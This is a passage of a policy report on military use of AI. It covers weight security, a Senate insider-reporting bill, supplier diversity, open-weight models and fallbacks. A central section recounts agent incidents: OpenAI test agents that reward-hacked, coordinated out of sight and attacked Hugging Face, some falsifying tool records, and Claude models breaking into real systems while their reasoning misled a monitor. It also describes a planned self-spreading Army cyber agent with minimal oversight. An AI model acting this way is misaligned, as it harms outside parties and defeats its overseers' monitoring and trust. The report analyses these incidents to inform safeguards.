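The leading developers seem to be well short of that. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard that was meant to stop most criminal groups but explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that target the company. That is roughly level 3 with a gap for insiders. Google's safety framework used RAND's levels that year and recommended level 4 for a model that could automate AI research, but that recommendation doesn't show what level Google had reached. No leading developer appears to have published an independent assessment placing it at level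 4 or 5 in 2026. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences, so some may be better protected than the public record suggests.

One useful defence is to limit how fast data can leave. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, is a terabyte. At 100 megabits a second, about the speed of a good home connection, a thief could copy it out in 22 hours. At one megabit a second it would take three months, which gives the developer far more time to notice. Anthropic's 2025 standard included such limits. They don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, and they can fail, as OpenAI's internet restrictions did in September 2026.

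Known thefts and leaks have mostly involved people who already had access. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked the weights of an older Mistral model. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage to benefit businesses in China, though he took information about Google's chips and data centres, not a model's weights.

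Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, cited the engineer's conviction in an October letter to Hegseth. He warned that a malicious insider could steal weights, reveal secret military uses of a model or insert a backdoor, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. The letter did not identify any new case of espionage at the Pentagon's suppliers. Earlier that year, in March, Banks had asked a Pentagon committee to study what sabotage of a leading model might look like, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026). In April, he and Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies to ask how they detect Chinese espionage, according to his office's *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).

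### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Congress had already directed the Pentagon, in the defence policy law for 2026, to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI (Nextgov, *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters*, 2025). Legis1 reports that section 6601 also requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI systems from theft or sabotage by other states. Neither provision gives the Pentagon a routine way to learn what has gone wrong inside a supplier.

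Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, want to change that with the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. They introduced the bill on 29 September 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). It would cover a company that has, or is seeking, Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. The company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did. The bill could therefore cover an integrator such as Palantir as well as a model developer such as OpenAI or Google. It would not cover an open-weight model that a force downloads and runs without a contract.

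Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would require these companies to disclose their security measures and who has access to the weights and training. They would also have to report suspected theft, sabotage or unauthorised access, and any past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being prompted. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate. The Pentagon would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules.

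Vincent and The Vanguard USA agree that companies would have 72 hours to report the gravest incidents, such as the theft of weights, but they differ on what a seven-day deadline covers. Vincent writes that companies would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model, once they discover that it is material. The Vanguard USA, which cites the bill's text, gives seven days as the defense secretary's deadline for passing an urgent report on to Congress.

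The seven-day deadline for companies may come from an earlier bill. Gillibrand proposed the broader Secure and Accountable Military AI Act in June, and the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon’s Use* (2026) describes that bill's deadlines in almost the same words as Vincent. The difference matters because a suspected backdoor that had not yet harmed anyone might count as a vulnerability rather than an acute risk.

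The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and has not become law. Its best chance was probably as part of the annual defence policy bill, and Banks described insider-threat reporting as part of that legislation in an interview carried by Fox. In the House, Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a weaker version, with guidance that companies would be free to ignore. Congress had still not agreed on the defence bill in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, but Gillibrand could reintroduce this one in the next Senate, which her party will control.

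The reports would help most when a model's weights are stolen. A force that knew of the theft could assume the enemy was studying the weights, restrict the model's riskiest uses and hurry the next version into service. But the three-day deadline runs from the discovery of the theft, and a careful thief may go unnoticed for months.

The reports would be much less likely to reveal a hidden backdoor. A company can report only what it knows, and backdoors are designed to escape ordinary tests. If someone poisoned the training data through a few hundred web pages, there may be no incident to report, because nobody broke into anything. A developer that had planted the backdoor itself would leave it out of its report. The reports could still help the Pentagon decide where to look. If a company disclosed that an engineer with access to fine-tuning data had been working for a foreign government, testers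 could search that data and the models trained on it, which is far easier than searching every possible input for an unknown trigger. They would need access to the data and the weights, but the published accounts of the bill mention only disclosure about them, not a right to inspect them.

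## Can an agent cause harm without an attacker?

An agent can do serious damage while pursuing the goal its user gave it, even if it has the facts right and no enemy is involved. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would make suppliers disclose cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. Several such cases occurred in 2026. In the best documented one, about 700 of OpenAI's agents helped break into another company's systems because they were trying to pass a test.

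### How an agent exceeds its authority

Suppose an officer tells an agent to confirm a fuel delivery for every battalion by 18:00. One battalion's tanker has broken down and there is no spare. The agent's account lets it change bookings across the whole corps, so it fulfils the instruction by cancelling a field hospital's delivery and sending that tanker to the battalion.

The agent exceeded its authority, meaning it took a step that served its goal but that its user had not allowed. It read the records correctly, so this isn't the ordinary multi-step error described earlier, and nobody planted instructions for it to follow. Greater accuracy would not stop an agent from exceeding its authority, and a more capable agent may find more ways to do it. A test that checked only for confirmed deliveries would count the run as a success.

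The officer's order was too loose, because it named the result but not what the agent had to leave alone. A lieutenant would know not to take a hospital's fuel without asking. The agent's account also had much wider permissions than the task required. If it had been able to change only its own division's bookings, the agent could not have changed the hospital's.

Training can make agents more likely to use such openings. Developers have agents attempt many tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour earns a high score. Suppose 20 tasks out of 100 are impossible, and the scoring program checks only for the right answer. An agent that follows the rules solves 60 tasks and scores 60. Another agent solves the same 60, then finds 15 more answers by looking in places it isn't allowed to, and scores 75. Training will favour the second agent's behaviour. If the program also gave a point for correctly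 reporting that a task was impossible, the first agent would beat the second by reporting all 20, scoring 80 to 75.

Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. The problem is old, but an agent with software tools can cheat in ways that affect people outside the test.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. Each agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access.

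Some agents found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

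Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on their message board.

Most of the agents already had the right flag, because they had worked out how ExploitGym generated it. But some had read a paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would also check how they got the flag. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI never included that check in its version of the test, so they could have passed by submitting the flag.

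OpenAI attributes the breach to four behaviours: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. It admits that it ran the test without the safeguards it gives customers. In a later evaluation, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software made the model less likely to compromise infrastructure, by a factor of up to 100 or more. OpenAI says its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but it was not running during this test.

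People also missed warnings. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using a message board, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI then delayed some training, which was one of the supply interruptions discussed earlier.

The agents' influence on one another resembled prompt injection, although no enemy was involved. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Of 533 agents on the board well before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. A few refused, including one that called the hacking "clearly unethical".

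METR's account is more independent than OpenAI's, but it has limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the account. The investigation's scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour, so the only evidence on that comes from OpenAI. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the more than a thousand very long transcripts. They could not rule out that the model had misled them, since it had also taken part in the attack.

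Agents falsified tool records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all in small and obvious trials. A military that plans to use such records to investigate incidents therefore needs to keep them where its agents can't change them.

### Claude's four intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January.

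In each test, Claude was instructed to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open by mistake. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits, and Claude was running without the cyber safeguards of the released versions.

| Model | Outcome | How it treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Got into a company's database and extracted login details | As real, but part of the exercise |
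| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then got into a security company's database | As simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application | As simulated, until it concluded the target was real and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

Anthropic first described the three July cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told that everything was simulated and had repeated this in its written reasoning. It withdrew that explanation on 9 September, a date given by Infosecurity Magazine, and wrote that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said it believed.

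Anthropic changed its explanation after rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents and altering the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same tool results without the earlier reasoning, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

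The causes differed between cases. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions would probably have helped. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

Anthropic has good reason to play down its models' faults, so its September account, which is less flattering than the first, is more believable. METR has agreed to investigate all four cases. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the inquiry is separate from METR's 5 November report on Anthropic's research. No findings from the inquiry appear to be public.

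When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. One of the company's monitors would have missed the original incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitoring that relies on a model's own account of its actions therefore has a serious weakness.

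### A British test and the Australian case

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. During a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The safeguards were again off, but this time the testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose, so a faulty network can't explain the behaviour.

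Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* mentions that AI agents also broke into Australian government computers without any instruction to attack. If so, this case is closer to ordinary use than the cybersecurity tests were. But the article describes the Hugging Face agents the same way, even though OpenAI had told them to attack test software, so it is weak evidence of what the agents in Australia had been asked to do.

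### How much of this applies to armed forces?

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened under unusual conditions. The models had orders to attack something, ran with fewer safeguards than customers get, and could reach systems that their testers thought they couldn't. OpenAI's agents also had very large budgets, and some ran for days. An agent that drafts supply plans inside GenAI.mil has far fewer opportunities to do harm, and it would be a mistake to apply Mythos 5's rate of about 80 per cent to it.

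Some of these conditions are more common in the military. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, "where Claude is not being instructed to conduct a cyberattack", but military cyber units give that kind of instruction. A copy of a model on a classified network may also lack the safeguards that the developer normally puts around it. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction came from ChatGPT's instructions and software, so it doesn't show how the same model would behave inside an integrator's product.

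Armed forces also hold exercises on networks built to look real. An agent that wrongly concludes it is in an exercise might attack a real system, as Mythos 5 did. Soldiers often get orders they can't carry out, such as an order to deliver fuel that nobody has. A good officer reports the problem, but an agent whose training rewarded only success might look for another way to carry out the order.

The consequences could be much worse than at Hugging Face, which was able to cut off access and replace its passwords. An agent that disrupted a hospital's network or broke into a neutral country's systems could cause deaths or a diplomatic crisis, and the affected government might not believe that nobody had ordered the agent to do it.

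Isolating an agent helps, but someone has to check that the isolation works. Anthropic and its partner wrongly believed for months that their tests were offline. OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environment through a shared service that supplied them with software. An agent on a classified network could misuse any services and accounts it can reach.

In the fuel example, besides narrowing the agent's permissions, the force could name the deliveries the agent must not touch and let it report that the task is impossible without counting this as a failure. Testers could also give the agent impossible tasks and check what it does when it gets stuck. Anthropic has added a test of this kind, a misconfigured exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted systems.

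These limits can delay work. An agent that stops whenever it lacks permission will sometimes stop when an officer would gladly have given it, and someone has to be available to answer. This is a minor problem for fuel deliveries but a bigger one for a team defending a network against a fast attack. That team may want the same persistence that caused trouble in July.

### The Army's supervised agents

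US Army Cyber Command is trying to extend its agents' authority gradually. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, which built agents for a few cyber jobs, such as data engineering, and trained them in a closed test environment. The agents have since begun working on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. People check the agents' work and retrain them before they move on to the next task, The Vanguard USA reports.

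The commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said on 12 October that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". He credited a "tight framework" in which each agent starts with the limited permissions of a new human operator. The command plans to loosen the limits step by step.

This is a sensible way to start, but Eubank's statement is only modest evidence that the agents are safe. He is judging his own programme, and the public account omits how many agents there are, how many tasks they have done and what would count as straying. Without the number of tasks, outsiders cannot calculate even a rough upper limit on the failure rate. OpenAI's experience also shows that agents can misbehave for weeks before the people in charge understand what is happening. A clean record under tight limits is weak evidence of how the agents will behave once the command loosens those limits.

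The Army will soon have to decide how far to loosen the limits on its agents. Under a separate effort called Project Griffin, it planned to award two contracts in October for agents that respond to attacks on its networks, so that a person "doesn't have to get on keyboard instantly". It had not yet decided which actions the agents may take. Eubank said the question was whether people are "ready to let the agent actually take action".

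### ECHOTRIBBLE

The same command is considering a project with much looser supervision. Help Net Security reports that Sam Biddle of The Intercept uncovered documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme for AI agents that would attack enemy networks. A public notice inviting proposals from companies appeared on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed its breach.

The aim is an agent that can find targets on a network by itself, disable or delete them, copy itself to other devices and then remove itself. It would contact the Army as little as possible. According to the project's web page, it "must operate with minimal human oversight". It is not known whether the programme has produced a working tool.

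That requirement has a military reason, since an enemy's isolated network may offer no way to contact the operators, and any message could reveal the agent. But it also rules out the main remedies that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted after their incidents. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The Army could not pause an agent it can't reach, and if the agent erased itself, investigators might have little left to examine. Experts told The Intercept that such agents could pass through civilian networks, like a water utility's, on the way to their targets.

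A weapon can work without supervision and still have firm limits. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges more than 15 years ago, spread far beyond its target but did little physical damage elsewhere, because its code checked for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment before it acted. ECHOTRIBBLE's operators would be able to set triggers that determine what the agent attacks and where. These could work as Stuxnet's checks did if ordinary code enforces them, but a model that interprets them itself could find reasons to disregard them, as Mythos 5 did with the evidence that its targets were real. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage.

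## Would more suppliers, open models or state-owned models reduce the risk?

More suppliers, open-weight models and a government-built model would each reduce some of these risks, but none would remove them all. A force may lose access to a model it relies on, or know too little about how the model works or how the developer made it. One flaw or attack may also affect many users at once, either because they share a model or because different models fail in the same way.

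| Remedy | Loss of supply | Lack of insight | Shared vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Helps if a backup is installed and tested | Little help | Helps, but models often make the same mistakes |
| Open-weight models | Helps a lot | Some help, though training data may stay secret | May make it worse, because enemies can study the same weights |
| State-owned model | Removes the developer but not the chip supplier | Ends the secrecy but doesn't explain the model | Enemies can't practise on a public version, but one flaw could reach everyone |
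| Contract and design measures | Help if the force rehearses them | Some help | Little help, apart from a fallback that uses no AI |

### The agreements of May 2026

The Pentagon responded to its dispute with Anthropic by signing up more companies. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with seven companies for its classified networks, and added Oracle a few hours later. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) quotes Emil Michael saying it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Some of the contracts were not yet final, and the Pentagon gave no prices or start dates. In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department promises a design that "prevents AI vendor lock".

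The eight companies do not offer eight interchangeable models.

| Company | Models | Other layers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The GPT models behind ChatGPT | – |
| Google | Gemini | Cloud, chips |
| SpaceX | Grok | Satellite communications |
| Nvidia | Nemotron, which is open-weight | Chips |
| Reflection AI | Open-weight models planned, none released at signing | – |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Not their main role here | Cloud |

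Of the companies in the May agreements, only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns Grok's developer xAI, supply leading proprietary models. The Pentagon already had contracts with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic in July 2025, according to Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. The May agreements therefore added cloud companies and two suppliers of open models, but no new developer of leading proprietary models. The two open-model suppliers are not fully independent of each other, because Nvidia has invested in Reflection, TechSpot reports.

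### What a second supplier is worth

A second supplier protects a force against losing the first only if its model is ready to take over. The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best public test of this. The Pentagon had three other developers under contract before the dispute began, but it took about eight months after the designation to stop using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

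In *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, a BBC investigation published by Prensa Libre, several people familiar with the work said the Pentagon had been using Claude until the week before, including in operations against Iran. This was well past the Pentagon's own deadline to stop using it. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official who co-wrote the experiments on automation bias, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools are not plug-and-play.

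The next change of model should be quicker, because more models are now approved. Someone drafting a memo on GenAI.mil can already paste the same request into another chatbot. Having other models available helps much less with a targeting agent whose prompts and tests were written for one model.

Several suppliers can also fail for the same reason. Two models may run in the same data centre, for example, or two developers may wait for the same Nvidia chips. Developers may object to the same uses too. TechSpot reports that several of the companies in the May agreements have said their technology will not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow. But they agreed to supply the Pentagon for lawful use, so it is unclear whether any would refuse an order.

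Sometimes no other supplier has an equivalent product. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the administration's attempt to ban the company from government work. The model is said to be very good at cyber operations.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

A force that uses a second model to check the first will catch fewer errors if both tend to misread the same reports. Suppose each model misreads 10 per cent of reports. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same report 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But if the second model also misreads half of the reports that the first misreads, both misread the same report 5 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.5).

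In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and counted how often two models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly had chosen the same wrong answer. On one set of about 14,000 questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent. These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how often two models fail together.

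In one study, models from the same developer or with the same basic design agreed on more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. This is probably because developers train on much of the same public text, though some wrong answers are also easier to mistake for right ones. The study tested models that are now old on multiple-choice questions and job applications, so the exact figures may not apply to intelligence reports.

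Combining the 60 per cent figure with the example gives a rough estimate of how much a second model helps. Out of 1,000 reports, both models misread 50, and they give the same wrong answer on 30 of those. If staff accept every answer on which the models agree and check the 120 reports on which they disagree, those 30 errors get through. One model alone would have let 100 through, so the second is well worth having. But if the models' mistakes had been independent, with each wrong answer picked at random from three, only about three errors would have got through.

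Models from different companies also tend to make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 means that errors rise and fall together exactly. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters with no shared bias reduces the typical error by about 8 per cent at a correlation of 0.77 and by about 32 per cent at 0.2. Some overlap is unavoidable because an unlikely event surprises every sensible forecaster, and the comparison with people is fair only if they faced similar questions.

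*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that none of them answered correctly. A few of those may have had faulty answer keys, but adding another model would probably not have helped much with the rest.

Shared mistakes also affect testing. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked answers as correct when they matched its own mistakes. A force that has ChatGPT grade Grok to save time may therefore miss errors that both models make.

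Difference alone does not justify choosing a worse model. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, employers who used the newest models picked better candidates than those who used a random mix, even though the newest models were more alike. Having two good models also helps during an attack, because the force can take one offline and continue with the other. But some prompt injections work on several families of models, so staff should test the backup against the same attack before they trust it.

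Using several suppliers does little to help a military understand its models. If each model needs 30,000 graded trials and each trial takes five minutes of expert time, testing three models takes 7,500 hours, and the testers still can't explain any model's behavior.

### What open weights give an army

Open-weight models protect best against losing a supplier. Once a force has downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back, raise the price or block particular uses. The force can run the model on an isolated network, retrain it on secret data and hire any competent contractor to maintain it.

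CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading proprietary model, makes the best case that open models would reduce the risk. It compares a model's weights to the technical data an army needs to repair a helicopter. The US Army turned down a bid for a new assault aircraft that was $3.6 billion cheaper than the winner's, because the bidder did not fully meet its rules on modular design. CSIS argues that a force without a model's weights likewise depends on the original supplier to retune and repair it. CSIS calls its evidence preliminary and asks the Pentagon to measure the effect on costs.

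CSIS also notes that armed forces already rely on open-source software, including the Linux operating system on Navy warships. Outsiders can read such software and find its flaws. The comparison is weaker for open models, because nobody can read a weight and work out what it does, as a programmer can with a line of code. Access to the weights helps testers, but if the training data is secret, they still can't check it for poisoned documents.

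Open weights also help the enemy, which can practise attacks on the model without having to steal a copy. The force could retrain its own version in secret, but that would only partly solve the problem.

Open-weight models also perform worse than proprietary ones, though this is a smaller disadvantage. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best proprietary ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

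Four months may be too optimistic for military work. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers can't train on, as on public ones. If the same were true of Epoch's four-month general estimate, the true lag would be nearly eight months. But the LessWrong analysis also warned that some companies that host open models run them badly, which would make the gap on private tests look too large.

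Models that trail the leaders can still be very capable. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

A bigger problem for the Pentagon is that the best open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was the top open model in Epoch's May comparison, with 151.6 points. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8, roughly level with a proprietary model OpenAI had released the previous January. The Pentagon is very unlikely to put a Chinese model on a network that handles strike planning, because testers can't reliably rule out a backdoor. The open models American forces can use could therefore be well over a year behind the best proprietary ones, unless newer American models such as Nvidia's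 Nemotron have narrowed the gap.

### Who recommends them

Two retired major generals made the case for open models in Fortune. Dees (2026) argues in *A retired general's warning* that closed models give a few private companies a veto over how the United States uses AI. Marks (2026) warns in *there's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems* that such companies can change a model or restrict access overnight. Fortune identifies Marks as a CNN analyst and lists no commercial ties for either man, but such short biographies are not always complete.

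Marks's warning holds for models that a developer runs itself, but not for the Pentagon's isolated copies of Claude, which Anthropic could neither change nor switch off. Dees proposes open-source models that the government and its closest allies can control and audit, and suggests that the government could develop them itself or with research institutions. He supports his case by writing that "we build our own ships", but private shipyards have built the Navy's ships for decades.

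Other advocates have more obvious interests. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says open models improve security, but Nvidia sells the chips that customers need to run their own models. Reflection, whose business is open models, was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $25 billion around the time of the May agreements. Roslyn Layton argues in a commentary for Federal News Network that open weights let the government test for bias and enforce rules of engagement. She is a senior vice-president at the consultancy Strand Consult and advises the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a good reason to give measurements more weight than endorsements.

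### A model of the military's own

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) makes the fullest argument for separating military models from commercial ones. The three work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, and at the messaging service Signal.

Khlaaf and colleagues start from traceability, which means documenting every part of a system from its origin onwards. Safety-critical and military equipment normally requires this so that inspectors can check whether anybody tampered with a component. A commercial language model can't meet that standard, because its training text comes from millions of web pages and many unnamed workers write or grade its training examples. Any of them might introduce a weakness. They add that an enemy can study the public version of a commercial model to attack the military version built on it. They conclude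 that it may be necessary to separate military models from commercial ones, and that governments should assess whether they can build military models without commercial sources.

Commercial models are trained on personal data about ordinary people, and Khlaaf and colleagues also fear that an enemy could extract this data and use it to choose targets. They want limits on its use in commercial training, and building a separate military model would not create those limits.

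They acknowledge that a separate military model would still make mistakes, and that anyone who could query it might still extract its training data. The developer's secrecy would end because the government would hold every record, but government engineers would understand the finished weights no better than OpenAI's engineers understand theirs.

Traceability would also conflict with performance. A strong language model needs trillions of words of training text, and no government has nearly that many in documents whose origin it can vouch for. A government could train a weaker model on a much smaller, checked collection, or it could copy the web and still face most of the problem it was trying to avoid.

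The computing needed to train a model costs less than many people might expect. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model slightly below GPT-5 on its index, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. If a chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, that training run would cost about $10 million. Epoch's speculative figure for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, which would cost about $870 million at the same rates. These estimates exclude staff, data and failed experiments, which could easily cost more than the final run.

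Hiring staff would probably be the main obstacle to the Pentagon building its own model. Reflection's founders came from Google DeepMind and raised $2 billion in October 2025, but still had no model to release when they signed with the Pentagon the following May. The Pentagon would recruit from the same small group of people, usually at lower pay and with security clearances required. It would also have to train a new model every few months to keep up.

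A government model makes more sense for a narrow job. A detector that finds vehicles in drone footage needs labelled images, which armed forces have, and far less computing power than a language model. Testers can also certify it more easily. For general work, retraining somebody else's model on military data is the realistic compromise. Vincent reports that the Pentagon has begun to deploy "military-tuned" versions of leading models, but these carry over whatever was in the original's training data.

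State ownership would also mean that no company could refuse a military use of the model. People who think elected leaders should decide how the military uses AI will see that as the main benefit, but those who valued Anthropic's limits on surveillance will see it as the loss of a safeguard and would need Congress or the courts to replace it.

### Contracts, copies and rehearsals

A military can reduce its dependence without changing where its models come from. Bright and colleagues, some of whom work for a defence contractor, propose many ways to do this in their guide to avoiding lock-in.

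| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Data layer that works with every supplier | Tried in Pentagon experiments |
| Work spread over several clouds | Tried by the Army |
| Standard interface between applications and models | Common in ordinary software |
| Government rights to data and retrained weights | Proposed as standard contract terms |
| Stored copies of model versions | Proposed, though the Pentagon's copies of Claude partly served this purpose |
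| Switching exercises every three months | Proposed |
| Automatic transfer to a backup model | Proposed |

Bright and colleagues report that, in the Pentagon's experiments, a shared data layer kept systems available more than 99.5 per cent of the time across several suppliers. That allows up to 44 hours of downtime a year, which is fine for most planning but not for air defence. The figure covers data systems, so it doesn't show that language models can replace one another as smoothly.

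A **portable interface** is software that translates an application's requests into each developer's format, so engineers don't have to rewrite every application when the model changes. In the earlier headquarters example, it would mainly shorten the three weeks of connection work and leave most of the other 24 weeks unchanged. Bright and colleagues also recommend converting models to a common file format. That works for open-weight models and a force's own detectors, but a customer can't convert a proprietary model whose weights it never receives.

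Data rights are easier to obtain than rights to a model's weights. A force can reasonably insist on owning its prompts, test questions, corrections and records of use, which it needs to prepare a replacement. Bright and colleagues would also require developers to hand over the weights of any model they train on government data. CSIS thinks developers of closed models are unlikely to agree, because those weights contain most of the original product. A buyer as large as the Pentagon might get a narrower right, such as permission to keep running an installed version for two years after the contract ends.

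**Stored copies** would make that right useful. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few disks, so storing them costs almost nothing. The force also has to keep the prompts, the surrounding software, the test results and enough chips to run the model. Claude remained in use for months after its supplier and the Pentagon fell out, largely because the copies were already on the Pentagon's networks. A stored model gets no security fixes and has no information about recent events, so it is only a temporary solution.

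Rehearsals would show whether these measures work. Once a quarter, a headquarters could move a day's planning to its backup model without warning the staff. Testers would record how long the change took, which agents stopped working and how many more errors officers found. A rehearsal would disrupt some work, and a force at war might reasonably postpone it, but it would give a much better estimate of how well the force could cope with losing its main model than a contract that lists two suppliers.

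**A fallback without AI** is the only measure here that isn't affected by any model's supplier, errors or weaknesses. The US Naval Academy went back to teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or destroy satellite navigation. The equivalent for a headquarters is a staff that can still build a target list or a supply plan from maps, databases and ordinary software.

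A headquarters that lost its AI software would work much more slowly. In the Maven exercises, about 20 people using the software matched the work of more than 2,000. Without it, those 20 could do perhaps 1 per cent of the work by hand. A force therefore has to decide in advance which jobs must continue, such as warning units of an attack or moving fuel and blood, and keep enough trained people to do them. There seems to be no public account of a large American headquarters rehearsing the sudden loss of its language models. A rehearsal would need no new technology, but commanders would have to keep staff whose jobs the software was supposed to make unnecessary.
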